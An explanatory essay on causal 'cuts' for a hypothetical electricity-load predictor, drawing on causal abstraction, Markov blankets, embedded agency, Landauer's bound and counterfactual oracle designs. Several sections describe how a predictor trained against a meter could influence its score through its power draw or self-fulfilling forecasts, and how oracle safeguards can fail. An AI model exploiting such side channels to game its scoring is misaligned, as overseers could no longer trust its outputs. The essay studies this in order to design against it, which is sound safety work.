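Spirtes and Scheines studied the same problem in medicine in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. A manipulation of total cholesterol is ambiguous because different amounts of each can produce the same total. In their invented figures, a person with medium total cholesterol has a 0.8 probability of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 0.1 probability if LDL is low and HDL is high. The average probability across their whole population is about 0.48, so "set total cholesterol to medium" could describe a harmful treatment or a helpful one.

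Rubenstein and colleagues describe this problem in real experiments. Diets that raised total cholesterol seemed to increase heart disease in some studies and reduce it in others, because the diets affected the two types of cholesterol differently.

A researcher who is asked what setting the total to medium would do could give the full range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying values, or reply "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines consider any of these better than a single number with no warning. A randomised trial would produce a single number, and nothing in the data would indicate that the number depended on how the experimenters had changed the total.

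A utility could be misled in the same way. Suppose it announces 100 megawatts on many cold days, and three quarters of its runs happen to be short. The load on those days averages 102 megawatts, although it is never 102 on any one day. If a software update later makes every run long, the load after the same announcement will be 105 megawatts.

The forecast is in one respect easier to deal with than total cholesterol, which nobody can change without changing LDL or HDL. Somebody can change the forecast's digits after the machine has finished. James Woodward and others define an intervention as a "surgical" change, which can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the need for this condition with a drug that has no effect of its own. Patients who take it recover faster because of the placebo effect,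 so the experimenter's action affects their health, but not through the drug.

Ordering a longer run to get a forecast of 100 fails Woodward's condition, because it changes the load through the power supply as well as through the households. Letting the machine finish and then replacing its answer with 100 satisfies the condition, provided that the replacement uses hardly any power. Changing the announcement from 90 to 100 this way lowers the load by 2 megawatts, from 103 to 101 after a short run and from 107 to 105 after a long one. Because the reduction is the same in both cases, the effect of the announcement is no longer ambiguous, though the computers themselves still affect the load.

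A theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues helps explain why a modeller might overlook that effect. In a model without loops, a modeller can drop any variable that no permitted intervention sets, and the smaller model is still exact. If the only permitted intervention is to overwrite Y, the modeller can drop the length of the run and R. Their influence then becomes part of the unexplained variation in L, as an unrecorded change in the weather would. Since the calculation affects both the forecast and the power draw, this unexplained variation may be correlated with the forecast. The smaller model correctly predicts what happens when somebody overwrites the forecast, but it has no arrow for the machine's influence through the grid.

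### Averaging over the ways to produce an answer

Some researchers would keep the coarse variable and treat the missing detail as random. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of two cheap insurance plans. One leads to an approved claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the effect of "give the customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous. They propose treating the coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones, with probabilities that represent the lost information.

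Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, offer a similar account for deterministic models with uncertain background conditions. Someone could in principle set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. But an ordinary heater with a fan spreads heat fairly evenly, so nobody expects it to do this. Knowing how the heater works therefore lets us assign a probability to each way of setting the room to 70°F.

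Such probabilities depend on who or what intervenes. In the insurance example, one company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and the other company does the reverse. A claim on a cheap plan therefore succeeds with probability 0.74 if the plan came from the first company and 0.26 if it came from the second, so a customer needs to know which company is choosing.

If a forecast of 100 comes from a long run with probability p, the utility's expected load is 101 + 4p. This average is a good summary as long as p stays the same. But training against the meter can favour predictors for when they draw power, and an earlier measurement of p would then be out of date. By contrast, an average describes a heater well because nobody selects the positions of air molecules for their effect on a score.

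### When the cut is good enough

Ambiguity is harmless if the different ways of producing an answer agree on everything the user cares about. Suppose the utility wants to know only whether the load will exceed 110 megawatts, the most its main cable can carry. Depending on how the predictor reached its answer, the load is 103 or 107 with a baseline forecast of 90, and 101 or 105 with an announcement of 100. The cable is safe in all four cases, so the utility can ignore the difference.

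Spirtes and Scheines give a similar medical case in a second version of their example, where heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium now gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever type of cholesterol is high, so the effect is determinate. The example also includes another disease, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium still has an ambiguous effect on that disease. Similarly, the utility may know that its cable is safe without knowing how much its computers will add to the electricity bill.

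Exact agreement of this sort is unusual. In the cholesterol example, it requires two probabilities that could have taken any values to be equal, and standard methods of causal inference assume that such coincidences don't happen. The utility's question is more forgiving because many different loads give the same answer. Even so, the answer depends on the forecast:

| Forecast that households hear | Load after a short run | Load after a long run | Above 110? |
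|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 111 | 115 | Yes |
| 60 | 109 | 113 | Depends on the run |
| 75 | 106 | 110 | No |
| 90 | 103 | 107 | No |

The two runs give different results for any forecast of at least 55 but less than 75, so a baseline in that range would be a poor choice for this cable.

Beckers and colleagues give a general way to state how much a coarse model may disagree with a detailed one. They compare the result of solving the detailed model and then summarising the solution with the result of summarising the intervention and then solving the coarse model. If the largest difference over all permitted interventions and background conditions is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α. Setting α to zero gives an exact notion of abstraction.

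The utility's best coarse equation is L = 123 − 0.2Y, which is off by 2 megawatts after either run. No single equation can do better, because the two loads are always 4 megawatts apart. At the baseline of 90 the equation gives 105, so the true load is between 103 and 107. The cut is sound for this question because the cable's limit is outside that range, but it would not be sound if the limit were 106.

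The user chooses how to measure the difference. Beckers and colleagues point out that a researcher uninterested in people's height can give errors about height no weight. Similarly, a utility concerned only with the cable can ignore the temperature of its machine room. Its engineers have to state that choice, because the tolerance covers only the quantities they include.

They also have to guarantee that only the permitted runs can happen. The 2-megawatt figure assumes that R is always 1 or 5, and a new program might draw more. A circuit breaker that disconnected the computers if they drew more than 8 megawatts would protect more reliably. At the baseline of 90, the load could then never exceed 102 + 8 = 110 megawatts, whatever program was running. The breaker would not prevent other effects of a run, such as the memory delays that reveal an answer's length to another program.

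Random variation makes the cable question harder. Suppose the load is normally distributed around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. At the baseline of 90, the chance that the load exceeds 110 is about 8 percent after a short run and 27 percent after a long one. A utility may still treat the runs as equivalent despite this gap of about 19 percentage points if it can accept a difference of 20, but may not if it can accept only 10.

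Beckers and colleagues prove that if the detailed model is itself only an approximation, summarising it can multiply its error by a factor that depends on the summary. When the summary replaces the load with a yes-or-no answer, a very small error can change that answer. If the true load is 110.05 megawatts and the detailed model gives 109.95, an error of a tenth of a megawatt produces the wrong answer about the cable.

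A modeller can use the average error, or the probability of a large error, instead of the largest error. Beckers and colleagues offer versions of both and argue that leaving out rare cases is often the whole point of an abstraction. The ideal gas law, for instance, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. If one run in a hundred is long, the equation L = 121 − 0.2Y has an average error of only 0.04 megawatts, although it is wrong by 4 megawatts after a long run.

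The average error is a reasonable measure if long runs occur for reasons unrelated to their effect on the load. It is risky if training selects predictors by a score that the load can influence, because the rare case may have the best score. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, relied on interactions missing from its wiring diagram. For a predictor trained similarly, the largest error over all possible runs is the safer measure.

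A cut at the output can therefore be sound for a stated target and tolerance, given a limit on what the machine can do. Each further target may require a finer description of the output. The description must include the run's energy use to cover the electricity bill, and the timing of memory access to cover what another program can detect. If every effect counts and the tolerance is zero, then under the abstract invariance condition any two runs that differ in any effect must have different output values. The output variable would then have to describe the whole physical run, and a forecast of 100 would be a small part of its value.

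## Can a boundary drawn round the machine catch every effect?

An output variable that holds only the forecast misses many effects of running the machine. A designer could leave that variable unchanged and also hold at a baseline every other variable through which the machine interacts with its surroundings. This requires a boundary between the machine and the rest of the world. Standard theories of rational action assume such a boundary, and researchers who try to do without that assumption have found input and output surprisingly hard to define.

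### Input and output for a machine inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, she is smaller than it, and her choice is an event in it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they write that embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels. A world much larger than the agent may even contain copies of the agent, and a boundary round one machine would leave those copies outside.

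In the causal diagram for the load example, the predictor's output variable Y works like Alexei's controller, and do(Y = 90) is like pressing a button. But the computer in the utility's building is in Emmy's position.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a problem for an agent that is certain of its own behaviour. The agent gives every other action a probability of zero, so the probability of an outcome given one of those actions is 0/0. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to announcing 100 on a cold day therefore can't work out the effect of announcing 90 by conditioning on Y = 90. Intervening on Y avoids the division by zero, but someone first has to decide which part of the machine is Y.

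The best-known dualistic model is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Each environment takes AIXI's actions as input from outside and doesn't have to model how they are produced. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single probability distribution for the whole history of actions and observations.

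One of Wyeth and Hutter's test environments repeats each action back to the agent, so after outputting a 1 the agent observes a 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever it outputs. They proved that some infinite sequence of outputs prevents joint AIXI from learning the rule reliably. On that sequence, the combined probability it gives to the correct observations falls towards zero.

This is a worst case. No computer program can generate the troublesome sequence, joint AIXI might never produce it, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know how the agent would behave in ordinary use. They show that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. They also describe another embedded variant, reflective AIXI, that avoids the problem.

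More generally, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. After each action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that action was likely. In the load example, a predictor designed this way might announce 90 and then infer that the day is mild, just as a stranger reading the forecast would. An agent whose actions come from outside its model doesn't make this inference.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an embedded agent exactly. The environment is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Life can simulate any computer program, so in principle it can simulate an agent. The agent is an automaton that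 occupies some of the cells. It has input cells, output cells and cells for its internal state, with one rule for producing outputs and another for updating the state.

This definition takes the input and output cells as given. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to an agent interacting with a separate environment, provided that its input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that determine its internal state over some number of steps. A designer therefore gets a clean input channel by counting everything that can affect the interior as input, which engineers rarely do. The utility's engineers would list weather data as an input to the predictor but probably not the temperature of the machine room, although a cold draught was enough to disrupt Thompson's evolved circuit.

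The condition also concerns only what comes in across the boundary. In the Game of Life, a cell can affect all eight of its neighbours, whether or not the designer has labelled those neighbours as output.

We can also draw the boundary of a real machine in more than one place. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program, the boundary might enclose a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The utility could draw a boundary round its forecasting program, the computer that runs the program or the whole building. The fans that cool the processors are outside the first boundary but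 inside the other two.

### Markov blankets

One mathematical candidate for a boundary is the Markov blanket, a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If z stands for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket, this means

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

In a causal diagram, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why the last group is included, suppose a meter shows that a building is drawing 3 megawatts, and only the computers and the lights use power. If you then learn that the lights are using 1 megawatt, you can infer that the computers are using 2. The lights' power use therefore belongs to the blanket of the computers' power use, although neither affects the other.

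The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of cells, organisms and minds. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that this mistakes a feature of a model for a physical boundary. They call the modelling tool a Pearl blanket, after Judea Pearl, who introduced it, and the supposed physical boundary a Friston blanket. Moving from the first to the second requires extra assumptions, and they find that writers seldom state them.

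They illustrate this with Friston's 2013 simulation, in which particles in a "primordial soup" clump together. The particles influence one another through Newtonian and electrochemical forces. To find a blanket, Friston draws an arrow wherever one particle affects another electrochemically, labels the eight most densely connected particles as internal, and traces their direct causes, their direct effects and the other causes of those effects. In a picture of the soup, this blanket surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane.

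Bruineberg and colleagues see no justification for leaving out the Newtonian forces. One particle may push another even though the model has no arrow between them. They also point out that a blanket can't determine what is inside a system, because the modeller must choose the inside before looking for the blanket. The same problems would affect a blanket round a predictor. If an engineer's diagram shows data cables but no power cables, the blanket will consist of data ports and miss the machine's effect on the grid.

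A blanket may also include things that nobody would regard as a boundary. When a doctor tests a patient's knee reflex, the tap of the hammer activates neurons in the spinal cord, which a command from the patient's brain can also activate. In a simple diagram of this, the hammer belongs to the blanket of the brain's command because both act on the same neurons.

Abram Demski's 2023 post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* raises a different objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. The argument starts from a diagram with a variable for each small region of space at each moment. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, another writer's summary of his position, gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on a stimulus. A modeller has to choose the blanket without knowing which way the grasshopper will go. If the blanket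 encloses both landing places, it also encloses empty air, and if it leaves them out, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the hop.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside independent of the outside, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. It need not be a fixed set of nodes in a diagram. Demski agreed that he had made an unnecessary assumption and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

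The exchange left some questions open. Wentworth thought the original argument had still shown that simple accounts lack a way to represent where the agent is. Demski worried that a blanket with no straightforward relation to a causal diagram might lose the causal properties needed to talk about input and output.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) present a practical algorithm for finding Markov blankets that move. It labels each small part of a system as inside, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. In simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, whose flame moves along to new material. They caution that finding a blanket shows only that a system can be divided in that way.

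Demski's worry matters for a cut because a cut has to hold variables at a baseline as well as observe them. An observer can measure the grasshopper's skin temperature wherever it lands. But to fix that temperature from outside, somebody would have to act on different regions of space depending on where it hops, and we would need causal abstraction to say whether "set the skin temperature" has a definite effect.

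However, the grasshopper is not an obstacle to every cut. The argument was about finding a boundary that contains all of the agent and nothing else, whereas a cut can include some empty air. Suppose a scheduling program sends the utility's forecasting job to whichever of two server halls is less busy. A boundary round both halls catches the job's effects in either case, but it also catches the effects of every other job in the halls.

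### The covering condition

A cut depends on causes, so a boundary can be useful for it without making anything statistically independent. The boundary must cover every effect of a run, which means that holding its variables at their baseline values stops anything in the run from making a difference to the other variables outside the run. A set of variables does this if and only if it contains a variable on every directed path from the run to the rest of the world.

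Such a set is sufficient because an intervention removes the arrows into the variables it sets. Pearl (1995) notes in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that a change to one variable can affect only its descendants, the variables that directed paths from it lead to. If the set contains a variable on every path out of the run, holding the set at baseline breaks every path, and none of the other variables outside is still a descendant of the run.

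If the set misses a path, we can choose the functions in the model so that each variable on that path copies the one before it. A change in the run then travels along the path to the outside world even though the set is at its baseline, so the set does not cover every effect.

This second half of the argument concerns the whole set of systems a diagram allows, and a particular system may be an exception. Suppose that whenever the predictor's computers draw 5 megawatts, the utility automatically switches off pumps that use exactly 5 megawatts. The computers have a path to the total load, but their net effect on it is zero. Mao and Little (2025) draw the same distinction for a related condition in *Front-door Reducibility*. Their equivalence theorem holds for all models that share a diagram, and a formula that happens to fit one dataset does not show that the diagram meets the condition.

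Pearl describes a set of this kind as one that "intercepts all directed paths", but he used it to estimate effects from observational data. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, while an unobserved gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Researchers can then use measurements of tar to work out the effect of smoking without a randomised trial, provided that certain other hidden common causes are absent. They need this condition because they have only observational data. A cut doesn't need it, since the evaluator sets the variables instead of inferring their effects from data. The evaluator still needs a good model to work out what would follow from the baseline values.

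A run's direct effects satisfy the covering condition, because every directed path out of the run begins with one of them. The rest of the run's Markov blanket is therefore unnecessary for a cut. The direct effects may not form a blanket by themselves, however. Complicated weather, for example, may both lengthen a run and raise the load, so the run and the load stay correlated even after the cut removes all influence of one on the other.

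Mao and Little give a simple way to check a diagram: delete the chosen variables and see whether any directed path survives. In the load example, suppose the machine room needs cooling, which uses 0.2 megawatts for each megawatt of heat from the computers. If R is again the computers' power draw and H is the heat they give off, the load in megawatts on a cold day is

L = 120 − 0.2Y + R + 0.2H.

Like R, H is 1 in a short run and 5 in a long one. Batteries in the server racks can supply part of the power, so holding R at 1 does not hold H at 1.

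| Variables held at baseline | Load after a short run | Load after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 90 | 103.2 | 108 |
| Y = 90, R = 1 | 103.2 | 104 |
| Y = 90, R = 1, H = 1 | 103.2 | 103.2 |

In the second row, a path still leads from the computers through their heat and the cooling system to the load. In the last row, the length of the run doesn't affect the load, but it can still change the memory delays that a program on another chip might measure. To cover this effect, the list would have to include those delays.

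### A complete surface

Adding variables one at a time does not ensure that the list is complete. Thompson studied a circuit of at most 100 cells and still found influences he could not trace to any wire.

A designer can avoid this problem by imagining a closed surface round the machine and including every physical quantity at every point on it. The surface doesn't have to block anything. Physical influences travel through space, so any path from the inside to the outside must cross the surface, whether or not anybody has thought of that path. A complete surface therefore meets the covering condition by construction.

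This is easy to check in the grids that Lewandowski and colleagues describe. In Life, an influence spreads by at most one cell at each step, including diagonally. A machine that occupies a 10-by-10 block of cells is surrounded by a ring of 44 cells. If somebody fixes the colours of those 44 cells at every step, nothing the machine does can affect the cells beyond the ring.

The colours have to stay fixed throughout the run. Lewandowski and colleagues show that the longer the period considered, the more of a cell's surroundings affect it. A cell's next colour depends on its 8 neighbours, but its colour after two steps depends on the nearest 24 cells, and after three steps on the nearest 48. A cell's influence spreads outwards just as quickly. For a run of 1,000 steps, a complete surface round the block of 100 cells therefore has 44,000 values, one for each of the 44 surrounding cells at each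 step.

Beck and Ramstead state the same idea for physical objects. If the boundaries of two objects go through the same sequence of states, the objects have the same effect on their environment, whatever happens inside them. A machine that made a difficult forecast would then have the same effect on the world as a dummy that reproduced its signals, power draw and heat.

Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that Markov blankets are very unusual in living systems because constant feedback couples an organism to its environment. A computer that draws power from a grid and responds to changes in the grid's voltage has similar feedback. Their objection is to the claim of statistical independence, so it does not affect a surface that only has to intercept causal paths, as long as the surface lasts through every round of the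 feedback.

The surface also needs an end in time. When a run finishes, the machine is warmer and slightly more worn, and it holds data left over from the run. Intermediate results in its memory may speed up its next reply, and its casing takes a while to cool. If the surface ends with the run, the machine's final state has to count as part of the surface. If the final state isn't counted, the designer must keep the surface in place for as long as any of these traces remain.

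Some effects of having a predictor don't come from any run of it. Households might use less electricity simply because they know the utility has bought a forecasting system. No path leads from a particular run to this change, so a surface round the machine doesn't cover it and wasn't meant to.

### Heat and Landauer's bound

Engineers can reduce what crosses the surface by shielding the machine against radio noise, running it from batteries and sending its data at a steady rate. If they could stop everything except the answer from crossing, the output variable would cover every effect.

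An argument that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961 implies that ordinary computers can't reach this point. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, which means that the cell must give off heat. The minimum for each bit is

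E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Conventional processors lose information constantly. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can recover the inputs from a 0. Processors also overwrite their memory many times during a run.

Landauer's minimum is tiny. A run that erased 10¹⁸ bits would have to give off about 0.003 joules of heat, enough to lift a one-gram weight by 30 centimetres. Actual machines give off far more. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased 100 bits, this would be more than two million times the minimum. Better engineering could reduce the heat of a run enormously, but not to zero as long as the machine erases data.

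Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. In 1973 Charles Bennett described how a machine can record every step, copy out the answer, and then undo the steps in reverse order until its memory is back in its starting state. Such a reversible computer needs no minimum amount of energy for the calculation itself, provided it can run as slowly as necessary.

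This exception makes little difference to a working predictor. Predictors today run on processors that are not reversible, and a reversible machine running at a useful speed would still lose some energy to friction or electrical resistance. The copied answer also takes up memory, and clearing that memory for the next forecast is an erasure. A forecast in whole megawatts below 128 takes 7 bits, so clearing it must give off at least 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

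In practice, a covering set therefore always contains something besides the answer, although heat near Landauer's minimum would be far below any tolerance a utility might set.

### Choosing a baseline for everything

A cut also needs a baseline value for each variable on the surface. For the forecast alone, the engineers chose 90, the default, but baselines for other quantities are harder to choose.

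| What crosses the surface | Possible baseline | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 90 | Nobody outside learns the real forecast |
| Power from the grid | 1 megawatt | It has to agree with the heat given off |
| Heat | 1 megawatt | It continues after the run ends |
| Electrical and radio noise | A recording of an earlier run | No instrument records all of it |
| The final state of the machine | Cool, with its memory cleared | Clearing the memory gives off heat |

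The baselines have to be consistent with each other. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a baseline of 5 megawatts coming in and no heat going out would mean that the machine keeps accumulating energy. A machine that is switched off could have a baseline of no electricity and no heat, but it wouldn't produce a forecast of 90, so someone else would have to supply the forecast.

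The simplest way to get a consistent set is to use one complete earlier run. If the utility chooses a short run that ended in a forecast of 90, the baseline load on a cold day is 103.2 megawatts. But nobody can record every physical quantity on a surface. The engineers would have to choose which ones to measure, and they could overlook some that matter, just as someone drawing an ordinary diagram might overlook the Newtonian forces. Recording every quantity would guarantee that every effect is covered, but any list short enough to use lacks that guarantee.

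Some of the same quantities also carry influences into the machine. The network cable brings in weather data as well as carrying the forecast out, and the grid's voltage affects the computers while their power draw affects the voltage. If somebody physically held the whole surface at its values from an earlier run, the machine would receive the earlier day's weather data. The cut therefore has to separate outgoing from incoming influence, even where both pass through the same wire.

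The answer itself is the hardest quantity to hold fixed. If engineers could make everything at the surface of the machine room repeat an earlier run, the screen outside would show that run's answer, 90, every day. No effect of the new calculation would get out, so the utility would have no use for the predictor.

A scoring rule can avoid this by holding the surface at baseline only in a simulation. As with the path-specific objective, the scoring program receives the real forecast and the simulated world receives the baseline. The scoring program must also be inside the surface, because it is a physical process that reads the forecast and draws power. If the simulation is accurate, the target is 103.2 for every forecast and every kind of run, so the predictor gains nothing by influencing anything outside the surface.

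The real effects return once the utility publishes the forecast of 103.2 megawatts. The load is then about 100.6 megawatts after a short run and 105.4 after a long one.

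## Can the cut be placed on the whole run, or on the computation wherever it occurs?

A designer who draws a closed surface around the machine needs a baseline for every physical quantity that crosses it. The designer could avoid listing these baselines by using a single counterfactual, a description of how things would go if circumstances were different. The counterfactual could be that nobody reads the answer, that the run never happens, or that the computation gives a different result wherever anyone carries it out.

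### Hiding the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. In the load example, the predictor would store a forecast of the day's peak in the morning, and a random draw would then decide whether to hide it, perhaps with a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If the forecast is not hidden, the utility shuts the predictor down with a score of zero before reading and publishing the number. If it is hidden, households hear the default of 90, and an automatic system later scores the stored forecast against the meter reading.

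Let E be the event that the answer stays hidden, and let I_E be 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise. If F is the quantity in question, the score for an answer o is

R = I_E S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative squared error, meaning its expected value is highest when o is the expected value of F. Published answers always score zero, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected load given that nobody reads the forecast. Because nobody reads the forecast under E, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), and the predictor cannot change its target by choosing a different answer.

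Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors saw it, each profit became 70 percent of its hidden value plus 60 percent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. By their formula, a network that has learned the hidden profits perfectly has a mean squared error of about 19 once investors read its forecasts.

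An error of this kind can be welcome. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent the predicted harm. His version of the oracle does not actually hide any answers. It plans with a model in which the answer goes unread.

Hidden days are useful only if the relevant events happen on them. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work yields a useful answer only if doctors try the treatment when they can't see the forecast. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the hidden days as training data. The draw comes after the forecast and the predictor can't foresee it, so the predictor can't detect any difference between the days that train it and the days on which people use it.

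Because of that same feature, the design does not prevent run effects. The computers have already used their electricity by the time of the draw. If we leave out the cooling system, the meter on a hidden cold day still shows 103 megawatts after a short run and 107 after a long one, so either forecast can earn a perfect score. The equation E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) then fails, because the answer and the power use are correlated even when nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude this case by assuming that the machine can affect the world only through its answers.

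*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle as a twin network, a diagram with one copy of the world in which people read the answer and another in which they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. But if we add the run to this diagram, it has an arrow to the load in both copies, and the arrow in the second copy leads on to the reward.

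Dai's account also requires that the oracle have no causal influence on the figures used to score it. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the scoring system is a physical object and is not causally independent of the oracle. One reply was that a program that only measures the distance between two stored numbers gives the oracle little opportunity to interfere. This seems right about the comparison, but it doesn't address the meter reading, which the predictor's electricity use can change without any tampering.

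### Supposing that the run never happened

The scoring rule could instead use the load that would have followed if the predictor had not run. This meets the covering condition automatically, because every causal path out of the run starts at the run. With no run and a default announcement of 90, the load on a cold day is 102 megawatts. The predictor can't change that target, so it gains nothing from its electricity use.

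But the actual day includes a run. If the utility publishes 102 after a short run, households use 2.4 megawatts less than they would have after hearing 90, and the computers add 1 megawatt. The load is then 100.6 megawatts, so the forecast is 1.4 megawatts too high.

| Basis for the score | Run | Best forecast | Load once published | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | Short | 103 | 100.4 | 2.6 |
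| Answer hidden | Long | 107 | 103.6 | 3.4 |
| No run | Short | 102 | 100.6 | 1.4 |
| No run | Long | 102 | 104.6 | 2.6 |

The errors without a run are smaller only because the forecast leaves out both the households' response, which lowers the load, and the computers' consumption, which raises it, and the two partly cancel out. If the run drew 2.4 megawatts, the forecast of 102 would be exactly right. A utility that knows how much power its computers draw could add that amount afterwards, outside the predictor.

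"No run" is also ambiguous, because the computers might be switched off, stand idle, or do another job. If the utility rents the spare time to a customer whose work draws 3 megawatts, the load without the forecasting run is 105 megawatts, not 102. What the staff do may also depend on why there was no run. If they planned a day without a forecast, they may just use the default, but if their software crashed, they may telephone a neighbouring utility for its figure.

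The utility can gather evidence about such days by leaving the predictor off on randomly chosen dates. It then has a meter reading for each date but no forecast to score. A week later, when nothing the computers do can change that date's load, it can get the missing forecast by running the predictor on the weather data it stored at the time.

Placing the cut on the whole run can't stop everyone else from forecasting. Rubi and Johannes (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider an oracle that answers questions about a world in which it does not exist. People in that world still want answers, so they would have a reason to build another oracle and consult it. The original oracle then has to predict what its replacement would have answered. If the replacement reasons in the same way, it has to predict the answer of its own replacement, and so on until the series settles on a self-fulfilling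 answer.

Supposing a world where nobody can build an oracle would end the series but make the answers less useful. Rubi and Johannes think such a world might still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI, since it would have no such AI to delay. They also doubt that anyone could say exactly what the supposition excludes. Ordinary trading programs sometimes make self-fulfilling predictions, and people have inflated asset bubbles without any machine. Nobody knows how to train for this world either, because an engineer can hide an answer at random or leave one machine off, but can't occasionally let a question play out in a world without oracles.

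### Several predictors at once

Several predictors can jointly reach a self-fulfilling answer even if each ignores its own influence. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that people will read the other's answer but not its own. The only stable outcome is a forecast that comes true once published.

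The load example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that households act on any forecast they can find, or on the default of 90 if there is none, and that the computers' electricity use doesn't count toward the load. Each predictor forecasts the load in a world without itself. A single predictor forecasts 102. With two predictors, each forecasts 99.6, the load in a world where the other publishes 102. With three, each forecasts 100.08, the load in a world where the other two both publish 99.6. As predictors are added, the forecasts approach the self-consistent value of 100, in the same steps as those of a utility that keeps announcing the last load it observed.

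Here the result is harmless, and in fact more accurate. But in the water-heater version, a forecast of 85 fulfils itself, so if two predictors forecast 85, both are right. Each can treat the other's forecast as a fact about the world that it isn't responsible for.

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw a simple case of this and warned users not to put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then estimate E(F | E₁), the outcome when its own answer is hidden. The users wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome when both answers are hidden. If each utility independently hides 1 forecast in 100, both will be hidden by chance on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests that different groups could coordinate by using the same random numbers. Both forecasts would then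 be hidden on the same days, though a forecaster who had not joined the arrangement would still publish on those days.

Rubi and Johannes propose to fill the gap with a simple stand-in, an oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The predictor then forecasts what would happen if people consulted the stand-in, so the series of replacements stops after one step. The default announcement of 90 already works this way for a single utility. A better stand-in might publish the usual load for a cold day, which is 100. The load would then be 100, and the predictor's forecast of 100 would come true apart from the effect of the electricity it uses. If the stand-in published 85 instead, the water heaters would be switched off. Because the choice of stand-in affects what happens, people have to make it themselves, and Rubi and Johannes warn against giving the predictor any control over it.

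### Copies and models of the predictor

A copy of the predictor causes a different problem. Suppose that half the households follow the utility's announcement and the other half use a free app, which runs a copy of the utility's program on the same weather data. If C is the app's forecast, the load on a cold day, again without the computers' electricity, is

L = 120 − 0.1Y − 0.1C.

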